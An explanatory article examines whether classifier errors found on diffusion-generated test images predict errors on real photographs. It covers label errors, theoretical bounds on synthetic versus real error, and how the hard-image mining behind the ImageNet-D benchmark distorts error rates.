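# Do Failures Found on Diffusion-Generated Test Images Predict Failures on Real Photographs?

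## What it would mean for a synthetic failure to predict a real one

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "plate", "minivan" or "golden retriever". Developers usually judge a classifier by counting its mistakes on labelled photographs. Since about 2022, researchers have also tested classifiers on generated images. They give a text-to-image model a prompt such as "a photo of a plate in the grass", generate many images from it, and count how often the classifier misses the plate. This method is cheap and can cover scenes that few people photograph. Whether the mistakes it finds predict mistakes on real photographs depends on what exactly one expects to carry over.

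### Average accuracy and rare contexts

A classifier computes a probability for every class on its list and predicts the class with the highest probability. The best-known list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The error rate on a test set is the share of images the classifier gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. If the test photographs are a random sample from a larger collection, the error rate estimates how often the classifier would be wrong on the whole collection.

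It can still be a poor guide to a small corner of that stock. The context of an image is the condition under test besides the object's class: the background, a texture or material, the lighting, the weather, another object in the frame. The overall error rate is a weighted average over contexts:

overall error rate = sum over contexts of (share of images in the context × error rate in the context)

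If one plate photograph in 500 shows a plate on grass, a classifier that misses every one of them loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on plates, which is too little to notice. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subsets and the aggregate score hides poor performance on them. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) therefore asks developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately. For ordinary image classifiers, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, use the term systematic error for a subgroup that a classifier often gets wrong and whose members share something a person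 can recognise. An example would be orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest, if the classifier often misclassified them.

Models are especially likely to fail on objects in rare contexts. Kattakinda and Feizi (2021), in *FOCUS*, point out that web photographs mostly show objects in their usual surroundings, such as ships on water and cars on streets, so a model can learn to use the surroundings as a shortcut for identifying the object. The shortcut fails when the object is somewhere unusual, such as a ship in a shed. Standard test sets are also collected from the web, so they contain few such cases and are unlikely to reveal these failures.

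### Why testers generate images, and how

The obvious remedy is to take the missing photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, in a randomly chosen room and at a set rotation and camera angle. The workers sent in 95,824 images, of which the team kept 50,000. At the team's estimate of a minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, wages come to roughly $24,000. That cost is manageable, but the limits on subject matter are harder to get around. Every object had to be indoors, movable, safe to handle and reasonably common, and the team dropped 52 classes as too rare. It also could not ask people to damage or permanently alter their belongings. Despite its size, the dataset has only about 160 images per class, or about 40 per class in each of the four rooms.

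Searching the web is cheaper, but it can only return pictures that somebody took and posted. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, describe generation as more flexible for rarer contexts, since a prompt can name any combination. Medical testers have the same motive for generating images. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration say that synthetic scans may help where patient data are scarce, as with rare diseases, but warn that their usefulness depends on more than visual realism.

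Most text-to-image models used for this are diffusion models. In training, a computer takes a real image and mixes in random noise, a little at first and more at each step, until only noise remains. With x₀ for the clean image and ε for the noise, the mixture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from near one to near zero as t grows. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a portion of the predicted noise at each of some dozens of steps. The text enters at every one of them; *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the layers in which features of the image interact with features of the prompt. Most systems also make two noise predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and use the difference to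 push the picture further towards the prompt. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the strength of that push, the guidance scale, as a variable in its own right, because the user sets it at generation time and it affects every step. So "the images a model draws for this prompt" is not one fixed population. It shifts with the settings.

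CLIP, a network that places images and text in one shared space, comes up constantly in this work. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a plate" and "a photo of a bowl" and choosing the closest. Testers can also use the similarity score to discard generated images that do not fit their prompts, or to retrieve matching photographs from a very large collection. A single study may therefore use CLIP both as a model under test and as part of the testing apparatus.

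In the narrower sense, a vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Google's Gemini models and Qwen3-VL are examples. Some researchers also use the term for CLIP, which only scores how well a text and a picture match (e.g. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*).

### Existence, size and ranking

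Say that a classifier does badly on generated pictures of plates on grass. At least three different predictions about photographs might follow.

The weakest sense of prediction is existence, which means that the classifier also has a higher error rate on real photographs of plates on grass than on real photographs of plates in ordinary settings. One misclassified photograph does not establish this, because every classifier gets some ordinary plates wrong too.

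The claim about size is that the failure is about as frequent on photographs as on generated images. The comparison can use either the raw error rate or the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary images of a class minus accuracy on images of that class in the context, with both sets from the same source. If generated images are a little harder with or without the context, the error rates will differ between the sources even when the drops are equal.

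Generated images predict a ranking if they put results in the same order as photographs do, even if the error rates differ. Someone choosing between two models needs the model that does worse on generated images to also do worse on photographs. Someone deciding which of a single model's weaknesses to fix first needs the order of those weaknesses to match, so that if the model does worse on grass than on snow in generated images, it also does so in photographs.

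An invented example shows how existence and ranking can hold while size fails. The figures are accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Context | Model | Drop on generated images | Drop on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on grass | A | 40 | 16 |
| Plate on grass | B | 24 | 8 |
| Leather backpack | A | 20 | 6 |
| Leather backpack | B | 12 | 3 |

Every drop on the generated images (left column) also occurs on real photographs (right column). In both columns, model A is more fragile than model B in both contexts, and grass is the harder context for both models. But the generated images exaggerate the drops by a factor of two and a half in the first row and four in the last, so dividing them all by a constant would not correct them. A buyer who only wants the sturdier model can trust the synthetic test here. An engineer who uses it to reject any model with a drop above ten points would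 reject both, although model B never loses more than eight points on photographs.

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. Correlation is a common way to report agreement between synthetic and real tests, but it can't detect this sort of error, because it measures how closely the points fit any straight line, not just the line where the two scores are equal. Robotics researchers, who test robots in simulators for similar reasons, encountered this issue earlier. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposed judging a simulator by a correlation coefficient between simulated and real performance. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) objected that a simulator can rank robot policies correctly even if the scores have no linear relation. It also objected that plain rank correlation penalises a swap of two nearly equal policies as heavily as a swap of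 two very unequal ones, and proposed weighting each ranking mistake by the real difference in performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds a comparison of which disturbances hurt each robot policy most, which amounts to a ranking of contexts.

A synthetic test can also estimate error rates closely and still rank models incorrectly. If two models have true error rates of 20% and 22%, a test that is off by two points for each can reverse their order. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), who work on drone images, make this distinction explicit in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* For them, trusting a synthetic benchmark means trusting its choice of model, whether or not its scores match those on real images.

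### What a fair comparison needs

Checking any of the three claims requires matched photographs, meaning real photographs of the same class in the same context as the generated set. Vendrow and colleagues set a strict standard for this match. The images should fit the original distribution in everything, including camera angle, zoom and the style of the object, except the one specified change. Any other difference that affects accuracy is a confounding shift, and it can be mistaken for an effect of the context.

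Each source of images also needs its own baseline, measured in ordinary settings. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on photographs of plates in ordinary settings and 75% on plates on grass, and that it scores 80% and 60% on generated images of the same scenes. Accuracy is 20 points lower on grass in both sources. A tester who skips the generated baseline and subtracts 60 from 95 will report a drop of 35 points, 15 of which come from the switch to generated images. In their benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues compare images in a context with generated images of the same classes in no particular context. They leave out any class with fewer than five usable images.

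Testers then have to check that each generated image shows what the prompt asked for. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes why it may not. A generator can render both parts of a request well separately but have had almost no training examples of them together, and then it tends to produce the common version of the object. A prompt for a dolphin with thorns may produce a standard dolphin. Such label errors bias the result in either direction. If the object is missing, the tester counts the classifier's correct answer as a failure. Metzen and colleagues list these false positives among the limitations of their method and see no reliable way to spot them without something like a human in the loop. If the context is missing, the image is easier to classify and the test understates the problem. Photographs need the same check. Kattakinda and Feizi gathered about 37,000 search results for objects in named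 settings and found that many lacked the object or the setting; their final dataset has about 21,000 images. The choice of which images to keep must also not depend on the classifier's answers, as it does in hard-image mining, where testers keep only the generated images that chosen models misclassify.

Finally, there have to be enough images. For a true error rate of 30%, the usual 95% margin is about 4.5 percentage points either way on a sample of 400 images, about 10 points on 76, and about 22 on 16. With a wide margin, it is still possible to show that a failure exists if the drop is large, but not to establish its size or settle close rankings. Zhi and colleagues have a sensible way of handling this for pairs of models, which, unlike a list of rankings, allows for an unresolved result. They compute an interval for the difference between the two models in each source. They call the pair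 preserved if both intervals exclude zero on the same side, reversed if they exclude it on opposite sides, and unresolved if either includes it.

### Where the photographs run out

The number 76 comes from that same study, which had 76 real drone images of road debris and 200 synthetic ones. This imbalance is typical, and generating more images does not make up for having few photographs. With 20 photographs and 10,000 generated images, the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates is still about 20 percentage points, nearly all of it from the photographs.

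Photographs of unusual combinations are scarce in *FOCUS*, even though it covers ten everyday classes and its images came from a deliberate search. The dataset has 1,606 images of ships with water in the picture, but only five of ships indoors, two of deer in the rain, and none of a frog while snow is falling. Five photographs give only a rough estimate of a classifier's error rate, since a classifier with a true error rate of 45% would still get all five right about one time in twenty. Some tests deliberately use combinations that lack photographs. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, studied how CLIP handles combinations absent from its training data, and Wiedemer and colleagues remark that the benchmark uses synthetic images because it needed novel pairs of attribute and object.

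Checking a synthetic test directly requires real photographs, but testers have no need of a generator where photographs are plentiful. Most direct checks therefore come, almost unavoidably, from contexts that are unusual but still photographed, and anyone who relies on such a test for something rarer is extrapolating. The generator may also draw those rarer contexts less accurately, because it too learned from photographs and has had few examples of combinations that hardly anyone has photographed.

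## What theory says synthetic error can and cannot guarantee

A tester with thousands of generated images and no matched photographs needs an argument that connects the two. Part of that argument is arithmetic about the images that do not show what the prompt asked for. The images that do match their prompts are harder to deal with, because a classifier may still treat a generated image of a plate on grass differently from a photograph of one.

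### What label errors do to an error rate

Let m be the share of generated images with label errors, and a the share of those images that the test counts against the model. If e_valid is the error rate on the remaining, correctly drawn images, the tester measures

e_S = (1 − m)·e_valid + m·a

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5%, one generated image in ten lacks the object, and the classifier never gives the prompted label for those images, so a = 1. The measured error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. More than two thirds of the apparent failures occur because the generator left out the object.

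Rearranging the formula gives a bias of m·(a − e_valid), so label errors inflate the measured error rate if the model does worse on faulty images than on valid ones, and lower it if the model does better. The direction depends on how the images are faulty. Metzen and colleagues distinguish images that lack the requested context, images that lack the requested class, and images unlike anything in the real world. A missing object pushes a towards 1, while a missing context pulls it down to the model's error rate on ordinary images. If a classifier gets 30% of images wrong when the context is present and 5% when it is absent, and the generator leaves the context out of 40% of its images, the measured rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, which is a third below the true rate of 30%.

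A tester who knows both m and a can correct the measured error rate by solving for e_valid. People can estimate m by inspecting a sample of images, but m alone doesn't determine e_valid. With a measured rate of 14.5% and m = 10%, e_valid could be anywhere from 5% (if a = 1) to 16.1% (if a = 0).

Earlier work studied the same problem in test data with wrong labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, considered test data labelled by a human with a known error rate. They first assumed that the labeller and the classifier are statistically independent, then derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for when they are not. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, shows how to estimate accuracy from wrong labels when the labellers' error patterns and the class frequencies are known. Independence seems a poor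 assumption for generated images, because combinations that a classifier has rarely seen are likely to be rare for the generator too.

Metzen and colleagues score each context on the median image out of 16, so a few bad images have little influence. The median stops helping once most of the images lack the object. They also check the images indirectly by running several models on them. On generated rear views of small orange minivans in front of a snowy forest, the older network VGG16 classified 25% of the images as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B classified 1% that way. If a quarter of the images had really shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B would presumably have classified those as snowplows too. This check only works if at least one model does well. When every model fails, someone has to look at the images to tell whether they are hard or wrong.

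Test sets of photographs also contain mislabelled images, so even a direct comparison between generated images and photographs compares two imperfect measurements. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) gradually increased the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet and another standard test set by removing correctly labelled ones, and compared models' accuracy under the original and corrected labels.

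### When comparing drops cancels the difference

Testers often look only at accuracy drops, hoping to avoid these problems, because subtraction removes any constant offset between synthetic and real images. The table shows what a synthetic test would measure under five hypothetical differences between the two sources, for a classifier that gets 5% of ordinary photographs and 25% of photographs in the tested context wrong, a drop of 20 points.

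| Difference between generated images and photographs | Error, ordinary | Error, in context | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is 10 points higher | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| 10% of all images lack the object | 14.5% | 32.5% | 18 points |
| 2% of ordinary images and 10% of context images lack the object | 6.9% | 32.5% | 25.6 points |
| 40% of context images lack the context | 5% | 17% | 12 points |
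| The odds of an error are three times as high | 13.6% | 50% | 36.4 points |

Only the constant offset in the first row cancels exactly. Equal rates of missing objects nearly cancel, since the term m·a drops out and the true drop is multiplied by 1 − m. The third row is more worrying because generators tend to have more trouble with rare combinations than with common ones. With the same label errors, a classifier with 5% error on photographs in both contexts would still show a drop of 7.6 points. The distortion in the last row can occur without label errors. If the look of generated images raises all error rates by the same proportion, the rates that were already high rise by the most points, so the drop is still exaggerated after subtraction.

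Synthetic error rates rank models correctly if all the models have the same a. They already share the same m because they see the same images, so the gap between any two error rates is multiplied by 1 − m and the order stays the same. But a can differ between models in a way that favours the worse one. Suppose the prompt asks for a ship in a harbour and the generator draws an empty harbour. A model that uses the harbour as a shortcut answers "ship" and is marked correct, while a model that looks for the ship answers "dock" and is marked wrong. If the model that looks for the ship has a true error rate of 5% and a = 1, and the shortcut model has 9% and a = 0.4, then with m = 10% their synthetic error rates are 14.5% and 12.1%. The shortcut model ranks higher even though its true error rate is worse.

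### Correct images in the wrong proportions

Even when m is zero, so that every generated image shows what it should, the synthetic test can mislead, because the generator may produce some kinds of valid image more often than they appear in real photographs. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) has a toy example in which each image is a single number between −1 and 1. The correct label is "plus" for positive numbers and "minus" for negative ones. Positive numbers make up, say, 80% of the real data but 20% of the synthetic data. The classifiers being compared answer "plus" whenever the number is further from zero than some threshold. They are bad classifiers because they cannot tell positive numbers from negative ones, but one may have to choose among them.

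With a threshold of 0, the classifier always answers "plus", which gives 20% error on real data and 80% on synthetic data. With a threshold of 1/2, it is wrong half the time on both. The first classifier is therefore better on real data and the second on synthetic data, even though every label is correct. Xu et al. use this example to study training. They compare a flexible family of classifiers, with thresholds from 0 to 1/2, to a narrower one, with thresholds from 1/4 to 1/3. If both families learn from real data, the flexible one does better, with 20% error against 35%. If both learn from synthetic data, the narrower one does better on real data, with 40% error against 50%. More generally, the order of two families is preserved as long as the better one loses less accuracy by learning from synthetic data than it leads by when both learn from real data. Ranking families correctly therefore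 requires less accurate synthetic data than estimating their error rates, and if the lead is wide, even a poor generator can be good enough.

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives the fullest account of what can happen when real images and generated images have different distributions, P and Q respectively. Its theory also assumes there are no label errors, since the same labelling rule applies to both. The theory concerns training, where a classifier learns to sort images into two classes from n samples of Q and then has to work on images from P.

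Their good case is the one where Q covers P. Any set of images that has some chance of turning up among photographs also has some chance of coming out of the generator, and no kind of image is more than C times as common in P as in Q. Then learning from synthetic data works about as it does with real data (Theorem 3). The excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, is at most a constant times

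√(ε_F + r_n)

Here ε_F measures how poorly the chosen type of model could fit the right answer even with unlimited data, and r_n shrinks like 1/√n. The constant grows with C. If ε_F is zero, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many images. A small trial used points in the plane, with synthetic points filling a disk and real points filling a ring inside it. Networks trained on either kind improved at similar speed, but results from synthetic training varied much more at small sample sizes.

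The same change of distribution gives a simpler bound for testing. If no kind of image is more than C times as common among real images as among synthetic ones, the real error rate of any fixed classifier is at most C times its synthetic error rate. In the toy example C is 4, so a classifier with 1% error on the synthetic data could have no more than 4% on the real data. This would be a guarantee if the condition could be checked, but Odunlami and colleagues point out that nobody can check it in realistic settings. Some older generators build every image from a short list of numbers, so their output probably occupies only a thin slice of the space of possible images, and no finite C covers real images outside that slice. Diffusion models may give every image some positive probability, but where that probability is tiny, C is so large that the bound is useless.

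### What happens where the generator draws nothing

A generator may instead never produce some of the images a camera would. Odunlami and colleagues split the real distribution into a part that Q covers and a part that it misses. They then define a rule that gives the best possible answer on the covered part and the opposite answer on the missed part. If the type of model is flexible enough to imitate this rule to within ε, some setting of its parameters is within ε of the optimal error on synthetic data and within ε of the worst possible error on the missed part (Theorem 4). This rule differs from the best rule only on images that the generator never draws, so both have the same error rate on generated images. If the missed part makes up 20% of photographs and the task is otherwise perfectly solvable, a model with almost no synthetic error can be wrong on almost 20% of photographs. If the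 generator misses everything, the model can be wrong on almost all of them.

More synthetic data cannot fix this, because the two rules agree on every generated image, however many there are. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

Error on generated images can differ greatly from error on real photographs even when every photograph the generator misses is very similar to an image it can produce. Researchers often measure the closeness of generated images to photographs by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose the brightness of the top-left pixel is an even number in every photograph and an odd number in every generated image, and that changing this pixel by one level, which nobody could see, turns one distribution into the other.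 The Wasserstein distance is then tiny, but the two sets have no image in common. A classifier whose answer is right when that pixel is odd and wrong when it is even would make no errors on the generated images and misclassify every photograph.

What makes this classifier so strange is that it reverses its answer over a tiny change in the image. A Lipschitz condition forbids that by capping how fast a function can change as its input moves. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, whose sign decides the class, and let f*(x) be the corresponding score of the best possible rule. Let L_f and L* be the caps on their rates of change. Take a generated image x that the classifier gets right, in the sense of agreeing with the best rule, and draw a ball around it with radius

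r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L_f , |f*(x)| / L* )

Neither score can reach zero inside the ball, so neither changes sign, and the classifier stays right. If the score is 2 with a cap of 4, and the best rule's score is 1 with a cap of 5, the radius is 0.2, the smaller of 2/4 and 1/5. The excess error on real images is then at most the probability that a real image falls outside all such balls (Theorem 7), even if the generator never draws a real image. A Wasserstein-distance version of the bound also holds again, though Odunlami and colleagues consider it more pessimistic. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result by a different method, with a bound that depends on how stable the model's behaviour is around both real and synthetic samples.

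I would not expect anyone to compute these balls for plates on grass.

The cap L* belongs to a perfect rule that nobody has, and image networks are known to change their answers after imperceptible changes to a picture, which makes L_f large and the balls tiny. The theorem is more useful for explaining an unstated assumption behind synthetic tests, that the classifier behaves smoothly between the generated image and the nearest photograph.

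### From training to testing

These theorems describe classifiers trained on synthetic data. In the tests considered here, the classifier was usually trained on photographs, and the generated images are the unfamiliar ones. The construction behind Theorem 4 still applies because it only requires a classifier that behaves differently on two sets of images, regardless of how it was trained. A low error rate on synthetic images therefore cannot guarantee a low error rate on real ones. Exchanging P and Q shows that a synthetic failure does not prove a real failure either, since a classifier can be right on every photograph and wrong on the generated images that no photograph resembles.

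Odunlami and colleagues tested whether real classifiers do anything like this, using eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, captioned all 10,400 photographs, and four recent generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated an image from every caption. HunyuanImage 3.0 needed so much compute that it made only 1,000 images, bringing the total across the four generators to 32,200. Since each generated image came from a photograph's caption, the content of the two sets should be roughly the same.

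They first trained a network to tell photographs from generated images, and it succeeded almost perfectly for all four generators. A perfect detector would mean that P and Q have no overlap. At 99% accuracy on an even mix, the distributions could share at most 2% of their probability. The detector may rely on traces of compression or rendering that have nothing to do with cats and bears, but the worst-case argument still holds, because a classifier could use those same traces to behave differently on photographs and generated images.

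Odunlami and colleagues then built such a classifier by training it on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. In the most extreme case, it got about 0.5% of generated images wrong and 99.25% of photographs. Anyone choosing models by synthetic score alone would have picked it. But making it required real photographs and deliberate mislabelling, and the researchers say that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a model.

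The last experiment used normal training runs for 90 networks from 14 families, including plain convolutional networks, ResNets, small vision transformers and simple multilayer perceptrons, with depth, width and other settings drawn at random. Each network was trained only on generated images, then tested on held-out generated images and photographs. For each generator, the two error rates rose together along a roughly straight line. The r², the share of the variation in one error rate that a straight line in the other accounts for, was as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image. Because the two kinds of image hardly overlap, Odunlami and colleagues attribute this relationship to the networks' inductive biases, meaning their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions over others. They acknowledge that they don't know why those biases help so much.

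The same paper calls synthetic test error "an unreliable proxy for real performance", despite an r² of 0.92. A correlation that high is enough to tell a good network from a very poor one, but not to rank similar networks reliably. Suppose the real error rates of the 90 networks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions from the fitted line would still typically miss by about 2.8 points, and if two networks had predicted error rates one point apart, the predicted order would be right only about 60% of the time. The r² of 0.92 is also the highest among the four generators, and a high correlation does not determine the size of the real error rate.

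The experiment makes it hard to believe that ordinary models behave anything like the worst case, but it does not measure how well synthetic tests work for rare contexts. These networks were trained on images from the same generator that produced their synthetic test images, and the real photographs used to test them showed ordinary cats and bears. That setup differs considerably from training a classifier on photographs and testing it on generated images of leather backpacks.

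### What a few real samples add

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, consider a model that has already been trained. They divide the space of possible inputs into small regions and ask how much the model's loss differs, within each region, between synthetic and real samples. If the regions are small enough, the gap between synthetic and true error is at most the average of these differences. The bound depends on the model's loss rather than on visual realism, so a generator that draws fur badly can still give an accurate error estimate if the model makes the same mistakes on bad fur as on good. But measuring the differences requires labeled real samples.

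Their experiments used simulated points and tables of data about bank customers, loans and incomes, with no images. They still show that raw synthetic error can be far from true error, even in the favorable case where the generator learned from the same records that defined the true error. On the bank data, synthetic error was too high for all eight classifiers, and roughly double the true error for most of them. A decision tree had the lowest true error of the eight, 9.4%, but the highest synthetic error, 24.3%. On the income data, the same kind of generator gave synthetic errors that were too low for several models, including a support vector machine with 19.0% synthetic error and 21.7% true error.

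Their remedy starts from 500 real labelled records and searches for generated records that the model gets wrong, that lie close to a real record, and whose loss matches the loss on that record. This gives a lower bound on the true error. On all three tabular datasets, the bound was below the true error for every classifier, and often close to it. For one model on the bank data, the bound was 9.6% and the true error was 10.2%. The method depends on knowing how common each region is among real data, which they estimate from the generator, so a generator with the wrong proportions could make the bound unreliable. Closeness between two rows of a table is also quite different from closeness between two pictures.

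A lower bound on a model's error rate can show that a failure exists, but clearing the model for use takes an upper bound, which has to come from real photographs. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate in some context is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 matched photographs, all classified correctly.

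## Benchmarks with generated backgrounds, textures and materials

Researchers can seldom find 300 matched photographs for a context rare enough to require generated images, so most benchmarks of unusual contexts have not included matched photographs. Researchers were already placing objects on backgrounds where they don't belong before text-to-image models could produce convincing images. ImageNet-D, a widely used benchmark from 2024, did this with a diffusion model and produced much larger accuracy drops than photographs of unusual scenes usually do. Much of that difference comes from how its makers chose the images.

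### Cut-and-paste backgrounds and borrowed textures

The test set ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (2020), consists of images in which an object cut out of one photograph is pasted onto the background of another. It has nine broad categories, such as dog and bird. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another photograph of the same category, while in Mixed-Rand it comes from a random category. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions are made by the same cutting and pasting, so the subtraction cancels much of the accuracy loss caused by editing artifacts.

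*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. On a photo of a cat repainted with elephant skin, the standard network ResNet-50 put 63.9% of its probability on "Indian elephant" and most of the rest on a species of lemur. People mostly rely on shape instead. The same kind of network learned to use shape after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet.

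Cut-and-paste tests are still in use and have become much more fine-grained. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They ranked the pairs by how much the new object differs from the scene's original class, using the internal class representations of ten trained classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar pairs than on the most similar. Pasting alone does not explain the drop, because every image compared is a composite. The drop also persisted after they controlled for the object's size, position and visible edges.

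For a minority of backgrounds, however, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the objects became less related. Measuring distance with image classifiers produced the steady decline, while measuring it with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, produced a different curve.

### The making of ImageNet-D

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate whole scenes, arguing that pasted objects look deformed or out of place and that style transfer gives no control over the background. They took the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photographs that paid workers took at home, and paired each class with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an existing catalogue. The resulting 61,811 combinations were written as plain prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack"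 or "A backpack made of leather".

They kept only shared failures from the resulting pool, which were the images that all four of their surrogate models misclassified. Three of the surrogates were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher resolution, and a ResNet50 version), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet50 classifier. The team had tried using one to eight surrogates and found that adding more made the remaining images harder for models not used in the selection, but the increase in difficulty was smaller after the fourth.

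Graduate students and then 679 online workers checked the remaining images. Each worker saw the name and definition of a class, such as "chair", and answered whether they could recognise a chair in each image and whether the object could serve as one. A yes to either question was apparently enough. Ten workers judged each image, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed hidden control questions. Agreement on a sample was 91.09%. This is a serious check that the object is present, although workers who have just read the word "chair" will find a chair more readily than workers who have to name the object unprompted. Neither question was about the context, so a canvas backpack could be accepted as a leather one.

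The finished set has 4,835 images: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials. Some of the errors seem to be caused by the context. For example, CLIP labels a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket.

### An easy pool and a hard benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on the whole pool, before any mining. It got 95.79% of the background images right, 94.02% of the texture images and 93.75% of the material images. The same model did worse on real photographs, scoring 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet.

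The comparison is fair only if CLIP chose from the same list of labels each time, since a longer list makes errors more likely. Zhang and colleagues don't give the list for each test set, and there is little indirect evidence. ResNet18 scores 57.15% in their ImageNet column, against roughly 70% on the full validation set, so they probably used only the photographs of the 113 shared classes. One of CLIP's wrong answers on a generated image is "mixing/salad bowl", which looks like ObjectNet's name for the class that ImageNet calls "mixing bowl". Sahota, in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, reran the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 on the finished benchmark with only the dataset's own labels and got 25.07%, not far from the published 21.61%. These results are compatible with a list of 113 names for the generated images. If CLIP had 1,000 names to choose from on ImageNet photographs,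 part of the 21-point advantage of generated images is due to the difference in list length.

An error rate of 4 to 6% is low, and some of it comes from faulty images, because the team measured it before people had checked the images. If 2% of the background images lacked the object and CLIP misclassified all of those, its error rate on the valid ones would be about 2.3%. There is no score for generated images of the same objects in ordinary settings, so nobody can compute an accuracy drop for the pool. The pool may well contain a few contexts where CLIP nearly always fails, but an average over 52,884 pairs of class and background would hide them. The 3,764 background images in the final set can come from at most 7% of those pairs.

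Accuracy falls sharply on the mined images. The 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 7.4% and 14.4%, and three CLIP models that were not surrogates scored about 22%. Five vision-language models scored 50% to 73%, but they had the easier task of choosing between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. Guessing would score 50% on this task, and LLaVA scored 49.65%.

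### Why mined images give no error rate

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images of plates on grass and 1,000 of plates on sand, and keeps only those that every surrogate model misses. That leaves 20 grass images and 200 sand images. The tester then tries two new models.

| Context | Model | Images kept | Errors among kept | Errors among the rest | Error rate, mined set | Error rate, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
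| Grass | A | 20 | 16 | 14 | 80% | 3% |
| Grass | B | 20 | 8 | 92 | 40% | 10% |
| Sand | A | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 20% |

On the mined images, model A appears to fail more often on grass than on sand, although it actually fails almost seven times as often on sand. Model B appears to fail half as often as model A on grass but actually fails more than three times as often. This is because model B and the surrogates fail on different images, and the tester has discarded the ones on which model B fails.

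In general, a model's error rate on the pool is

e_pool = s · e_mined + (1 − s) · e_rest

where s is the share of images kept, e_mined the error rate on those and e_rest the error rate on the others. A mined benchmark supplies only e_mined. For the backgrounds in ImageNet-D, s can be no more than 4.2%, since CLIP ViT-L/14 was a surrogate and missed only that share of the pool. CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 79% of the mined background images wrong, which accounts for at most 3.3 points of its error rate on the pool. Without e_rest, the total could be anything from there up.

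Mining also concentrates label errors. If 100 images in a pool of 10,000 lack the labelled object, all the surrogates will probably misclassify them. If all the surrogates also misclassify 200 valid images, faulty images make up 1% of the pool but a third of the mined set. This explains why Zhang and colleagues needed so much human checking, and why any errors the checkers missed matter more here than in a random sample.

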